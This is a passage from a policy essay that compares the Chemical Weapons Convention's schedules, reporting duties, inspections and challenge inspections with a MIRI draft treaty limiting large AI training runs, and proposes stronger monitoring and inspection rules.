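A treaty could also ban particular training techniques by name, as the schedules list chemicals, but the list would always be out of date if it took as long to update as the schedules did after the Salisbury attack. Sarin is as dangerous today as it was in 1997, so its entry remains useful, whereas training techniques change every few years and the most dangerous ones may not exist yet. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about twelvefold in the 27 months between the attack and the amendment.

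Chemists partly solve this problem by listing whole families of chemicals that share a core structure. Any competent chemist can check whether a new molecule has that structure. Britain also requires licences for close variants of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as versions with different isotopes, but exempts some medical products that contain tiny amounts, including certain cancer treatments. Families of algorithms are much harder to define. Two programs can look different and do nearly the same thing, so a developer could rewrite a banned method and argue that it was new.

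The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques avoids this difficulty by requiring permission for any technique not on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies invent and sell new compounds without asking the OPCW. If it worked like the MIRI list, a drug company would need international permission before making any new molecule in quantity. Supporters of the list can answer that no new molecule could kill everyone, whereas a new training method might lead to an AI that could. This argument justifies more caution about large runs than about small university experiments.

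A milder procedure could follow the convention's Schedule 2 rules. A plant that decides during the year to make more of a listed chemical must declare the increase at least five days before it begins, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. A university that wanted to test a new method with 2 × 10^22 FLOP could likewise declare the test in advance and go ahead unless inspectors objected. The inspectors would probably need more than five days to understand an unfamiliar algorithm. Runs close to the main limit would still need explicit approval.

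### Which treaty is narrower?

The convention forbids much less than a ban on large training runs would, because it prohibits almost nothing that a legitimate business wants to do. Industry has little use for Schedule 1 chemicals, and companies can still use the others for peaceful purposes. A ban on large training runs would stop work on which companies spend billions of dollars.

The Convention's reporting duties are far wider than its ban. A chart by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention shows, for the last year it covers, 2 declared facilities for Schedule 1 chemicals, 36 for Schedule 2, 40 for Schedule 3 and 602, nearly nine in ten of the total, for organic chemicals that appear in no schedule. The number of declared facilities worldwide must run to thousands, since 66 countries with something to declare filed their reports for 2025 on time, according to the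 OPCW (2026). In Britain, even a company that imports a few grams of a Schedule 3 chemical has to tell the government.

The inspections are short and rare. By August 2025 the OPCW had inspected industrial sites 4,891 times, or about 170 times a year since 1997. At plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, inspectors give five days' notice and stay no more than 24 hours unless the host country agrees to an extension. A country can receive at most 20 inspections a year at these plants and Schedule 3 sites combined. Each of India's 642 facilities of these two kinds therefore has about a 3 per cent chance of a visit in any year, or slightly more if some are too small to qualify for inspection.

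This inspection rate would be far too low for AI. At the same rate, inspectors would have about a one in 400 chance of visiting a data centre during a month-long forbidden training run. A later visit might still find residues in a chemical plant, but not in a data centre. An AI treaty therefore needs continuous monitoring at the sites where a forbidden run is possible.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft | Ban above 10^26 FLOP only |
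|---|---|---|---|
| What is illegal | Toxic chemicals for hostile use, in any amount | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | The largest training runs |
| Legitimate work lost | Very little | Most new frontier models and some scientific ones | The largest new general models |
| Who has to report | Much of the chemical industry | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Owners of large data centres |
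| Typical monitoring | Occasional visits of one to four days | Continuous | Continuous |

A treaty with a high limit could therefore affect fewer sites than the convention does, but its inspectors would watch each one much more closely. The MIRI draft combines close monitoring with a low limit. Its supporters can't cite the convention as evidence that industry would accept the draft, because chemical companies agreed to much lighter requirements.

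The convention also depends on national law to reach those companies. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act places duties on companies, universities and individuals, according to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Some other governments have been slower. According to the OPCW's background paper on 24 countries that belong to a conference on weapons in the Middle East, 14 have comprehensive laws to carry out the convention, five have partial ones and five have none, including two that are not parties to it. An AI treaty could begin with fewer national laws, because most of the advanced chips are in a few countries.

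### Exemptions and breaches

The Convention's exemption for law enforcement lets police use tear gas, but governments can interpret it broadly. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 100 of the hostages died. Russia could describe the operation as law enforcement. An AI treaty that exempted policing or national security would invite similar claims about much more powerful systems. Applying the same exemptions to every agency would be safer.

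The convention's greatest success is in disarmament. By 2023, its parties had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that they had declared, and the United States was the last to finish. Even the strongest states had to give up their stocks, which makes the convention fairer than the NPT. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, which adds some pressure to join, but Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. The MIRI draft would put similar, and probably stronger, pressure on non-members by denying them AI chips.

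Syria shows that destroying all declared weapons does not prove that a country has none left. It joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that everything it had declared had been destroyed. But the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it documented many chemical attacks after Syria joined, some of which it attributed to the Syrian armed forces. President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities began to cooperate. In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs from Assad's time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Similarly, a government could surrender all the chips it had declared and appear to comply while hiding a data centre.

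The convention has a strong tool against secret sites. Any party can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another party's territory. The inspected state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. Yet no state has ever asked for one, even after the Salisbury poisoning or the chemical attacks in Syria. Governments may fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

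Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in the MIRI draft on the convention's, but Article III of the draft seems to reverse the convention's voting rule. It requires the executive council to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft should instead let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority of the council objects, which would require a council with more than two members.

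An AI treaty should also make such visits routine, because they deter very little if members are afraid to request them. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without accusing the other of a violation. An AI treaty could similarly give each member a yearly quota of short-notice visits to sites it chooses, including undeclared ones.
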